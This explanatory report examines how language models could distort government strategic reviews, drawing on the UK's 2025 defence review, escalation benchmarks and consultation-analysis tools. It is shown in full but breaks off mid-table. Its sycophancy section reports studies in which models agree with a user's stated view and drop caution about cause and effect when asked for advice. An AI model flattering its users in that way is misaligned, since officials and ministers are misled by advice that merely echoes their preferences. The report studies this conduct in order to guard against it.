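# Risks of using language models in government strategic reviews

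## Strategic reviews and the language models now used in them

A strategic review is a formal government exercise that sets aims, priorities and resources for years ahead. The best-known kinds are defence reviews and national security reviews. Ministers commission a review to decide which threats matter most, what the country should be able to do about them and what it will pay for. These decisions shape budgets, equipment orders and alliances long after the review ends. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. Officials give the model a prompt, which consists of an instruction and any material to work on, and get back a summary, a comparison or a draft.

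Much of the work in a strategic review is reading and writing, so it is an obvious place to use a language model. The material is sorted, condensed and reworded in many successive steps, and a change at any step can alter the choice put to a minister.

Strategic reviews can fail even when no language model is used. General Sir Richard Barrons, one of the three people who led Britain's most recent defence review, told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that every review in his working life had failed, generally within two years. He said this was either because the reviewers had not foreseen later events or because they had left a large gap between ambition and money, as in 2010. A fair assessment of language models would therefore compare reviews that use them with reviews that people carry out unaided.

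### The stages of a review

Britain's Strategic Defence Review 2025 is a useful example because the reviewers described the process in some detail and used artificial intelligence in one part of it.

A review starts with terms of reference, in which the government sets the question, the limits and the people in charge. On 17 July 2024, ministers issued the terms for a defence review in the UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review 2024-2025* (2024). They appointed three external reviewers: Lord Robertson of Port Ellen, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons, a former commander of joint forces; and Dr Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert who had advised American presidents. They also fixed several points that later evidence could not change: the nuclear deterrent would stay, NATO would remain the cornerstone of defence, support for Ukraine would continue,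 and the plan had to be affordable on the path to spending 2.5% of GDP.

The next stage is the call for evidence, in which outside people and bodies send in responses. The reviewers published a set of propositions about UK defence and invited responses through a single online portal by 30 September 2024, with a limit of 500 words per proposition, according to a press release carried by PublicNow (2024). They also commissioned responses from the Ministry of Defence.

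Analysis turns the responses into an account of what respondents know, want and dispute. Somebody has to group the responses by subject, condense them and decide which ones senior people should read in the original. This is the least visible stage, and the one where the British team is known to have used AI.

The British reviewers sought most of their outside challenge before drafting, whereas textbook accounts place it afterwards, when outsiders attack a finished argument. In October and November 2024, the reviewers convened 27 panels with more than 150 experts, according to the appendix to the UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025). Each panel wrote a note of its findings, and the reviewers collated the notes before settling any recommendations.

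Barrons told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the team finished a first draft on 20 December 2024 and then went through about five solid drafts, most of which improved the prose without changing the recommendations (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

Conclusions reach ministers at the advice stage. Officials normally give their advice in a ministerial submission, which sets out options for a minister to decide on. External reviewers have more direct access. Robertson and the other two reviewers met the Defence Secretary almost every week and the Prime Minister and Chancellor several times, so ministers saw the conclusions as they developed.

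Ministers made the decision through a "write-round", in which departments comment on a proposal and agree to it in writing. Robertson thought this part could have gone faster. On 21 May 2025 he told a conference that the final draft had gone to the government two months earlier and had yet to leave the Treasury, according to Shephard Media's *A "bolder, more radical" UK Strategic Defence Review will be published*. The government published the review on 2 June 2025. It accepted all 62 recommendations and kept some of the underlying material secret.

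### What the software did in the 2025 review

Luke Pollard, then a junior defence minister, disclosed the use of AI in written answers to Parliament in October 2024. George Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, printed the text. More than 1,700 individuals and organisations had sent over 8,000 responses to 23 propositions, and the responses came to more than 2.2 million words. (Counts of the propositions vary. A footnote that UK Parliament added to Robertson's evidence gives 24 formal propositions, which the team split and supplemented to make 35.)

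Robertson told MPs that reading every response would have taken the reviewers years, but the minister's figures suggest a smaller task. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, one person could read 2.2 million words in about 147 hours, or four working weeks. Split among the secretariat of about 20 people, that is roughly a day each. Close reading with notes takes several times longer, but a team would still need far less than years.

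Comparing responses is harder to divide among several readers. Each proposition drew an average of about 350 responses, totalling some 96,000 words, the length of a long novel. A reader has to keep all of it in mind to see which arguments recur, which conflict and which appear only once. Software that groups and summarises text makes this comparison instead, and so produces the first overall picture of what respondents think.

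Pollard told Parliament that AI was helping the team to "comprehend and analyse" the responses but was not replacing human judgment, and that only the three reviewers made drafting decisions. In a further written answer of 21 October, *Strategic Defence Review*, Pollard (2024) said that the tool gave the team more time to read responses in depth and discuss them, and that the ministry had awarded the contract under an exemption for research and development. The ministry would not name the tool. In December, in a second answer headed *Strategic Defence Review*, Pollard (2024) referred to "several technology providers", and Robertson spoke of "a couple of these tools", so the team may have used more than one product.

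The day after publication, the supplier, a small British company called Oxford Dynamics, announced that its AVIS platform ("A Very Intelligent System") had analysed and sorted the responses. Its co-founder Edward Jackson gave the fullest public description of the work in DSEI's *SME plays major role in delivering UK's Strategic Defence Review* (2025). AVIS did summarising, search and clustering, which groups texts with similar content, on data infrastructure from the American company Palantir. Jackson told DSEI that users could trace every output to its source material and that the system ran "air-gapped", which usually means without any network connection.

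The two accounts differ slightly on that last point. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* (2024) reports that the review's secretariat, in reply to a freedom of information request, described a segregated cloud, such as a virtual private cloud, with no direct connection to other systems. Such a cloud uses software to separate its users from others, which is weaker than a physical gap, but both accounts describe a closed system.

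It is harder to establish how much of AVIS was a language model. In September 2024, when the company won an agreement with the ministry worth up to £2 million, Jackson told Defence Online (2024) that AVIS was, in simple terms, a combination of a search algorithm and a large language model such as ChatGPT. After the review came out, he described it in Harwell Campus' *AI Start-Up Oxford Dynamics Supports Government with Strategic Defence Review* as a collection of AI agents with access to search. Both descriptions are of the product in general. In these statements, neither the ministry nor the company specified which component did which job on the responses. Developers now usually use language models to summarise free text, so one probably wrote the summaries, but search and clustering can run without one.

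Robertson and Jackson also described the tool differently. Robertson told MPs that it does not "come to conclusions" and only sorts. Jackson, praising its transparency, told DSEI that "every conclusion it delivered" could be checked against the source. Jackson's word seems more accurate for a summary, because a statement that most respondents want faster procurement is a conclusion about the evidence, whether a person or a model writes it, even if it is far from a recommendation. Robertson's own account had shifted by July 2025. In the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he told peers that the team had needed AI to "scrutinise" the responses, which involves much more than sorting them.

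Robertson told MPs that the reviewers had read all the responses from inside the ministry and quite a substantial number of the others. That is partly reassuring, but it also means that the reviewers saw the ministry's evidence in full, while an unknown part of the outside evidence reached them through the tool. The government had hired external reviewers to challenge old thinking, and they might have found an alternative to it in the outside responses.

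The panels were a partial check at best. According to the published appendix, their job was to test the department's responses to the propositions. Pollard described their role more broadly, saying they challenged the responses in general, and Robertson told MPs that the panels had looked at the representations people had made. If the appendix is right, the experts mostly tested what the ministry thought, and they could have missed any error in how the software had grouped or condensed the public's views. The appendix sets out the three phases of the review but does not mention AI.

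### Drafting with AI in American intelligence

The British ministry said that its tool helped to analyse responses and that the three reviewers alone made the drafting decisions. The Central Intelligence Agency, by contrast, plans to use AI in drafting. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software in the coming years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, such an assistant "will help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. Key judgments are the headline conclusions at the front of an intelligence assessment, and often the only part that a busy minister or president reads.

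Ellis promised that the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He also expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade and mentioned more than 300 AI projects in the previous year.

He also disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the speech, calls the report "AI-assisted", while The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relays Politico's description of it as "fully autonomous". The first term could mean that an analyst used a model for some of the sentences, and the second that nobody intervened between the sources and the finished text. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, its readers or the checks it went through, so the disclosure is evidence that the agency has tried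 this, but not that the report was any good.

Intelligence assessments supply much of the threat picture on which a strategic review is based. A review team that does not use language models in its own drafting could still inherit wording that a model suggested for an assessment from another agency or an allied one.

Language models are also spreading in ordinary government work. Pollard (2025) confirmed in *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer of May 2025, that British defence officials may use approved language models when they develop replies to parliamentary questions, and that people remain responsible for the final text. Oxford Dynamics claims, in Harwell Campus' *Oxford Dynamics secures place on Digital Decision Open Framework*, that several Ministry of Defence teams have used its software since the review. According to SCSP, technical staff at the American military command for the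 Indo-Pacific work alongside operational commanders to put tools such as ChatDIA into service in as little as three months. Although these are not reviews either, they make it likely that the officials who staff the next review will already be in the habit of using language models.

The CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* that "only people can decide which path to follow", which is close to what Pollard told Parliament about the drafting. Both assurances are about who makes the decision, but a model can still change what that person decides.

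### Three routes from a model to a conclusion

The most familiar risk is false content. A model may invent a figure, credit a respondent with a view that nobody expressed, or drop the "not" from a sentence. An error in a summary of responses can pass into a panel's briefing, then a draft chapter and then advice, and the danger grows at each step because fewer people have the original to hand. Traceable outputs of the kind Jackson described protect against this only if somebody follows the links.

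Problems of selection and framing are harder to catch, because every sentence in a summary can be true. Suppose 350 responses deal with air defence. Most argue about the budget, but six engineers who have never met each report the same radar fault. A summary organised by how often each theme occurs will lead with the budget and may omit the fault or fold it into "other technical concerns". Checking each sentence against its source will not reveal what was left out. Framing affects how the remaining responses are described. "Respondents worried about the cost" and "respondents doubted that the programme was worth its cost" could both be fair summaries of the same responses, but they point a minister towards different questions.

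Human readers also choose what to include and how to present it, but twenty officials have different slants and can argue about them, whereas a single system applies the same tendency to all 8,000 responses. However, a tired official may skim the four-hundredth response or pass only familiar names to the reviewers, and a good search tool can find the six engineers in seconds if someone thinks to search for them. Whether the tool helps or harms a review depends on how the team uses it.

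Selection also matters because the first figure or version that reviewers see can influence their later judgments, even when it carries little information. Psychologists have demonstrated this effect, called anchoring, in many experiments. In a review, the first version of an argument may now be a language model's summary or draft.

The third route is people's deference to the machine. Automation bias means following a machine's output when it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not flag it. It can affect careful people, particularly when they are short of time and the output has usually been right before. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A team that rejects a sound warning because software produced it has also changed its conclusion.

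Groups can be deferential, as individuals can. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for a cohesive group's desire for agreement that stops it from weighing alternatives. A shared machine-written summary could strengthen that desire, because everyone would come to the first meeting with the same account of the evidence, including the same gaps.

Intelligence agencies had structured analytic techniques to counter several of these errors long before language models existed. These are written procedures that make analysts set out assumptions, evidence and alternatives step by step. They slow analysts down and leave a record that others can challenge. A language model can now fill in the steps as fluently as it writes a summary, and the exercise loses some of its value when it does.

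False content, omissions and deference to the model often occur together. For example, a model may leave a radar fault out of its summary of responses, officials who trust the summary may not look for the fault, and a later draft may falsely state that respondents raised no technical objections. Each problem needs a different remedy, however. Checking facts deals with false content, and sampling the original responses shows what a summary has left out. The main way to reduce deference is to change how people work, such as by having them write down a view before they see the model's output.

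### What a measurement would require

The ministry's answers and the supplier's accounts contain no error rate for the tool, no comparison with human sorting, and no example of a recommendation that changed because of it. They are therefore not enough to establish whether the software changed or improved any of the 62 recommendations.

A phrase that began in a model's summary would be very hard to identify in the published text. By June 2025 the draft had gone through several versions and a change in the budget, and had passed through the Treasury and the write-round. Robertson also told peers that if the reviewers had pulled punches, that was in the nature of a government review.

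A proper test would need two sets of teams working from the same responses, one with the tool and one without, and enough teams in each set to separate the tool's effect from ordinary disagreement between people. No government is likely to run a whole defence review that way, but a test on a single proposition, with about 350 responses and 96,000 words, would be manageable. One group of analysts could read everything in a few days while another worked from the model's summary, and a third party could compare the two groups' recommendations. The ministry already has the responses it would need. Without such a test, the closest evidence comes from experiments on separate tasks, such as summarising, drafting and checking, and from inquiries into past failures of government analysis. The value of this evidence for a review depends on how closely those tasks and failures resemble the real work.

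## Setting the question and choosing the model

Someone using a language model for a review has to decide what to put in the prompt and which model to use, and both decisions can change the answer. The terms of reference for Britain's 2025 review also limited what the reviewers could conclude, but ministers published them and were accountable for them. An official may write a prompt in a minute, and often nobody else reads it.

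### Wording and background

Suppose army bases that offer a new housing allowance lose fewer engineers than bases that don't. An official could ask a model what these figures show, or what the ministry should do in response. The figures don't prove that the allowance kept anyone in the army, because the bases that offer it may also be closer to big towns. A careful answer to either question would point this out.

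Models tend to answer less carefully when asked for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models in 480 trials, using six scenarios of this type, all about organisations adopting AI, in which the evidence was too weak to show cause and effect. When the prompt called for academic scrutiny, the models held back from a causal claim in 92% to 100% of their responses. When it called for practical advice on the same figures, they held back in only 7% to 18%. Of the 200 responses to prompts for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only one kept the caution.

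The models could still identify the problem. A one-line follow-up asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The scenarios came from business, but reviews make similar claims about recruitment, deterrence and procurement, and officials nearly always want advice. A team can add the follow-up to every such prompt with almost no effort.

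Missing background causes a different problem, because a model tends to fill in what the prompt leaves out. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, described 15 Romanian legislative changes to six models and had each model write the most likely official justification, five times per change. The models did well on routine laws, such as those that carry EU directives into national law. For proposals that grew out of particular local politics, the models produced plausible reasons with no basis. The scores are rough, because language models did much of the grading and an official justification is not always the true motive. Much of what a defence review needs to know is local in the same way, such as why a programme slipped or what an ally has promised in private, and the model may invent it if the prompt does not supply it.

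Even a rewording that keeps the meaning can change the advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for free-form advice to the American president on a fictional crisis over Taiwan. They scored how far two answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Substituting synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they treated 0.25 or more as a real difference. All five models exceeded that threshold when given the same prompt repeatedly.

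The researchers then set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero. At that setting, rewording the prompt could change most models' answers more than randomness had. These models are now old, but newer ones are also unstable.

### Leanings in foreign policy

The fear that models lean towards force comes in large part from a set of simulations from early 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how models ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and the researchers scored each action from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios. No model reduced tension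 to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, where no nation had attacked another, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

The researchers suggested that scholars of international relations write mostly about how crises get worse, and that the models had learned this emphasis. They did not test this. Developers have long since replaced all five models. The simulation also gave the models authority to act, which no review team would do.

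A review team is more likely to ask for advice on a single question. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested seven models on such questions in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted different countries into 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances to make 66,473 questions. When the only options were force or no force, three of the models advised Britain and the United States to use force more than half the time, but none advised Russia, China or India to use it that often.

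A model's developer was a poor predictor of its leaning. When a middle option was available, the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger version. Differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation, and every model advised all five countries to cooperate more than 75% of the time.

The list of options also affected the answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared to favor war when it had two options, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was available. Some of its apparent preference for war came from how the question was set up.

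CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for practitioners, attributes the difference between countries to training data. The full paper calls this only a possible cause, which is fairer because the experiment did not examine that data.

The pattern did not hold in the team's next benchmark. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight newer models and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The models gave the United States the least aggressive advice of any country, choosing nuclear options in 10% of responses, compared with 31% for North Korea. The two benchmarks measure different things, but anyone who had concluded from the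 first that models are hawkish on behalf of the West would have wrongly predicted the results of the second.

A model's advice may differ between countries because their policies differ, not because the model is biased. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so identical advice to Pakistan and India would fail to account for the difference in their policies.

The models' leanings also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. A team that tests a model on one chapter of a review therefore cannot assume that it will lean the same way on the next.

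In a smaller check, the researchers added "None of the above" to the options and let the models say what they would do instead. The models chose this option in 19% of escalation responses and 39% of the others. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Ministers often choose such an option, and a closed list would have left it out.

Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to recommend. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses, so consistency doesn't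 guarantee restraint.

Models behaved very differently when they had an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games of up to 40 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the benchmark. The change of version may explain part of the gap, but the format probably explains more, because Payne's models had a rival to beat. None of them made a concession, although they could choose from eight, some of them only symbolic.

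GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the scenario. On Payne's 1,000-point scale, its median peak was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and 900 (beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack) in games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and there were few games, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, an official who adds "ministers must decide this month" to a prompt probably sees it as a scheduling detail, and it would be worth checking whether removing it changes the answer.

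None of these studies asked a model to divide a budget or plan an army for the 2030s, and neither benchmark compared the models with human experts. The studies are good evidence that advice on foreign policy can change depending on the model, the country and the options offered, but they do not show whether a given model would tend to recommend buying frigates.

### How far instructions can correct a leaning

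*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that calls to restrict models in national security are premature, because an ordinary user can reduce how much the models escalate. Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each change they made.

| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
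|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The summary of research, the sort of background an official might attach, made little difference. As might be expected, the most effective change was the instruction to reflect on de-escalation, the result the researchers wanted. If one sentence can make a model less likely to escalate, another about showing resolve might make it more likely to, though Elbaum and Panter did not test one. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a lower escalation score does not show that a model gave the right advice, which a review needs.

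They chose the Mistral model as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more readily than the models in the original study. But its starting score of 6.37 was lower than GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the same scenario. The two set-ups differ in some details, but the test may have been easier than intended.

Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers more alike, which a review team could mistake for reliability. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording the prompt still changed the advice at zero temperature, so ten matching answers to one prompt are weak evidence of what a slightly different prompt would have produced.

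### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has shown, comes partly from training. Developers have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations, so the process rewards agreement as well as usefulness. Okumura, who summarises this research, regards the loss of caution about cause and effect as a subtler form of sycophancy. A request for a plan signals that the user expects one, and the model leaves out the doubts. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment measured only the models' output and could not trace the cause to training.

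Users are poor at noticing sycophancy. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes a March 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the sycophantic responses more and often described the models that gave them as "objective" or "fair".

In a second experiment, in *Science Advances*, people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while software offered biased suggestions for the next words. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions, and most did not notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards helped. The suggestions were biased the same way whatever the user thought, so the experiment is evidence about how well people detect influence, not about sycophancy.

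Knowing about AI may not help either. In another study that Requarth cites, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance on law school admission questions but judged it less accurately. Nobody has yet followed experts using AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts. Officials are used to reading papers from people with an agenda, so they might do better than the participants in these experiments.

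Officials also have a particular reason to be careful about how they word a question, because they often know what the minister wants before the work begins. Suppose a defence secretary has said that she favours a larger navy. An official writes, "The Secretary of State is minded to expand the fleet. Assess the options," and the model returns a strong case for more frigates. The official did not write the case and so treats it as a second opinion. The official's submission then presents the analysis to the minister as evidence for expansion, although it reflects the preference she had already stated.

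Some human advisers also tell ministers what they want to hear, but their colleagues usually know who they are. A prompt can also contain a minister's preference that nobody has flagged, for example in a speech attached as background or an earlier draft with the minister's comments in the margin.

The prompt should state the government's fixed limits but leave out preferences that are still open to argument. For example, if the government has ruled out giving up the nuclear deterrent, the prompt should say so, or the model may spend pages on an option that nobody can take. If officials suspect that the prompt includes a preference, they can run it twice, once with that preference and once with its opposite. If the recommendation changes to match the preference each time, the team should give it no independent weight.

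### What the supplier controls

In November 2026 a freedom of information release showed that ten of eleven Cabinet Office AI tools run on US companies' models. One risk is losing access to those models. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*, a House of Commons committee reported in July 2026 that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies. The committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's latest models and later limits on access to OpenAI's. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concludes that the government must sort out funding for start-ups and build more of its own technology. Doing so would take far longer than a review. If a team lost its model halfway through a review, it would have to write the later chapters with a different model from the one that shaped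 the early chapters.

A supplier can also change the model without changing the name users see. It can replace the version behind the product, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every user's prompt, adjust the temperature or alter which documents the tool searches. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that such changes could matter a great deal, since a lower temperature, or fewer than 50 words of instruction, roughly halved a small model's escalation score. A supplier might make a change for a good reason, such as fixing a fault, and unintentionally shift the advice. Deliberate corruption of a model is a separate danger. As Lucau and Voicu point out, users are not told about a model's political leanings, which can differ between versions.

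The Ministry of Defence might have trouble tracing which models its staff have used. It does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). If a supplier announced that one version of its model had been faulty for a month, officials would struggle to find the affected documents.

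A department can avoid some of this by running a model on computers it controls. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, discusses this approach. The version then stays fixed until the department replaces it, but the model may be weaker. In the Romanian test, the three models that anyone can download averaged 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 for closeness to the official reasoning, while the three available only from their suppliers averaged 4.6. All three downloadable models came from Meta, another American company, so hosting them would protect a department from sudden changes but would not remove any leanings that came from their training. Those leanings would also recur across government if many teams shared one model.

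Teams that stay with a supplier can ask it to keep the same model version throughout the review and to give notice of any change in settings. In their nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use, including its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the underlying model.

### A test with ninety answers

In a day or two, a team can test how much these choices matter for its own question. The test uses three wordings of the question and three models, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 90 answers. Each run should use the same background material and start a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

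The arithmetic is easiest when the answer is a number. Suppose the question is how much of every extra £100 for defence should go on air and missile defence at home. The first wording is the plain question, the second opens with a sentence about recent missile attacks, and the third mentions that the minister favours air defence. Each cell below shows the average of ten runs in pounds, using invented results.

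| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Threat first | 24 | 27 | 24 | 25 |
| Minister's preference | 34 | 38 | 24 | 32 |
| Average | 26 | 29 | 23 | 26 |

Suppose also that repeated runs within a cell have a standard deviation, *s*, of £4, meaning that answers typically fall about £4 from their cell's average. Chance alone will produce some gaps between averages. The standard error of the gap between two averages of *n* answers each is *s* × √(2/*n*), and a gap more than twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance. This threshold is about £3.60 for two cells of ten answers each, and about £2.10 for two rows or columns of thirty.

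Changing the wording moves the average by £11 here and changing the model moves it by £6, both well beyond what chance would explain. With the plain wording, however, the three models' averages are within £2 of each other, so a team that had compared them on that wording alone would have concluded that the choice of model did not matter.

The difference comes from the bottom row of wordings, where mentioning the minister's preference adds £14 to Model A's answer and £16 to Model B's, but only £3 to Model C's, an increase that could be due to chance. The team should take the preference out of the prompt. It also has some reason to favour Model C, although a steady answer of £24 is not necessarily a good one.

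If repeated runs had varied by £15 instead of £4, no single answer would have been worth quoting, and the team would have done better to use the models to list arguments than to produce a figure. The team cannot tell from published results which source of variation will be largest for its own question. In the nuclear benchmark, the highest and lowest models differed by 15 percentage points, while adding sentences about threats and nuclear strikes changed any one model's result by at most 8 points. For other questions, the wording could matter more than the choice of model.

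Yes-or-no questions need more than ten runs, because the difference between seven yeses out of ten from one model and four from another may be due to chance. For written advice, two people should sort the answers into categories without knowing which model or wording produced them. At 300 words each, 90 answers come to 27,000 words, or just under two hours' reading for each person.

Agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers, because developers probably train the models on much of the same text. Before anyone runs the test, several officials should write down their own answers to the plain question, so that the team has the human comparison that both CSIS benchmarks lack.

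## Sorting and summarising the evidence

Analysts usually work through the responses to a call for evidence by listing the recurring arguments, called themes, and marking which responses make each one. Two British government teams have built tools that do this with language models. The Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers, built Consult, and the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. Both teams have published far more about accuracy than the Ministry of Defence has about the software in its own review. However, they worked mainly with short answers from the public, so their results are only a rough guide to a strategic review, where experts may send in pages of technical argument.

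### From responses to themes

Thousands of responses are too much text for one prompt, so the tool described in *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), splits them up. A model first labels each response as for or against the proposal, and the software then batches responses that share a label. A respondent who wants more frigates, but only if the navy can crew them, fits neither label well, and the condition may be the most useful part of the response.

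The model then proposes themes for each batch, but a rare argument may appear only once or not at all in most batches. Suppose 80 of 8,000 responses make the same argument and the software creates 160 batches of 50. Only about 14 batches would contain the argument more than once, so a model looking for common themes could easily miss it every time. CAT may reduce this risk because it shuffles the responses, repeats the search several times and looks for "golden insights", its developers' name for rare points that matter to policy.

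The lists from different batches overlap, so the model merges them. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) warns of "concept collapse", in which a model treats ideas as equivalent because they look alike. Wolof speakers in Senegal, for example, use *demokaraasi* more for solidarity and collective security than for a choice between candidates. The paper gives examples but no test results, though the problem could easily arise in a defence review. An energy company may use "resilience" to mean spare generating capacity, while an army reservist may use it to mean a population ready for war.

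Consult also rewrites the themes in neutral language. "Frigates cost too much" and "frigates are worth the money" both become something like "cost of frigates", so the team has to keep the for-or-against label beside the theme to know what people thought.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives the best measure of how many themes are missed by this stage. People had already drawn up themes for 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, and CAT worked without access to them. It found 124 of the 165 human themes, a recall of 75%. Recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Precision, the share of CAT's themes that matched human ones, was 50%. The extra themes may have included good ones that people had missed as well as errors, but the evaluation did not separate the two.

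### Who decides what counts as a theme

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested how much the themes depend on how people use a model. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that they put 63 United Nations documents about AI through four workflows. In the table, a code is a short label for a passage.

| Workflow | First output | Final themes |
|---|---|---|
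| Five experts reading by hand | Used as the standard for depth | – |
| Statistical model that groups words found together | No codes or quotations | 14 rough topics |
| Analysts working with a customised GPT-4 | 713 codes with quotations | 12 |
| Script that sends each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations, 57 overlapping themes | 9 |

All four workflows covered the same main subjects, including security and human rights. The experts also caught implicit assumptions and connections in the texts that the models missed.

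The script was the most automated of the workflows that used a language model, but it still depended on human choices. To reduce 57 themes to nine, the researchers wrote criteria for merging them and checked the results against the quotations. Whoever writes such criteria decides which themes remain. If a review team merges "ammunition stocks" and "spare parts" into "logistics", ministers may never learn which shortage worried people.

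Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the workflows, because each balances speed, cost, depth and control differently. They recommend that a model do the first coding, that analysts develop the themes, and that an accountable official sign off the method. They studied 63 polished English documents, using a 2024 model that sometimes failed to follow instructions and could not process very long documents. Newer models should do better on both counts, but someone will still have to write the criteria for choosing a workflow.

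For *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) observed Scottish officials who had to make similar choices in a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. For each question, Consult produced a shortlist of themes and the longer list it came from. The officials merged, split and reworded themes over several exhausting rounds, partly because they could not change the list after signing it off. Some of the changes were clearly useful. For example, the officials split a single theme on all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a theme for each characteristic, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to support.

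Other changes to the list of themes seem to have left out arguments that people had made. When reviewers later checked the themes Consult had given each response, they used the label "Other", for an argument missing from the list, 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded an unlisted argument as no argument. Some uses of "Other" were mistakes or a way to mark general hostility. But when the reviewers went back, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the responses, and they wished they had changed less.

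Human review therefore isn't automatically a safeguard. A team can keep the long list and test the shortlist on a few hundred responses before finalising it, which would expose many of the gaps while they are still easy to fix.

### How accurately the tools tag responses

Once the list is final, the model returns to every response and tags it with the themes it contains. Evaluators usually score the tags with F1, which combines precision and recall:

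F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a person assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. Evaluators then average the scores across responses.

In the largest test of Consult, 125 people checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). The table shows the test's main result alongside the Scottish result and two from CAT.

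| Test | Did people start from the tool's tags? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
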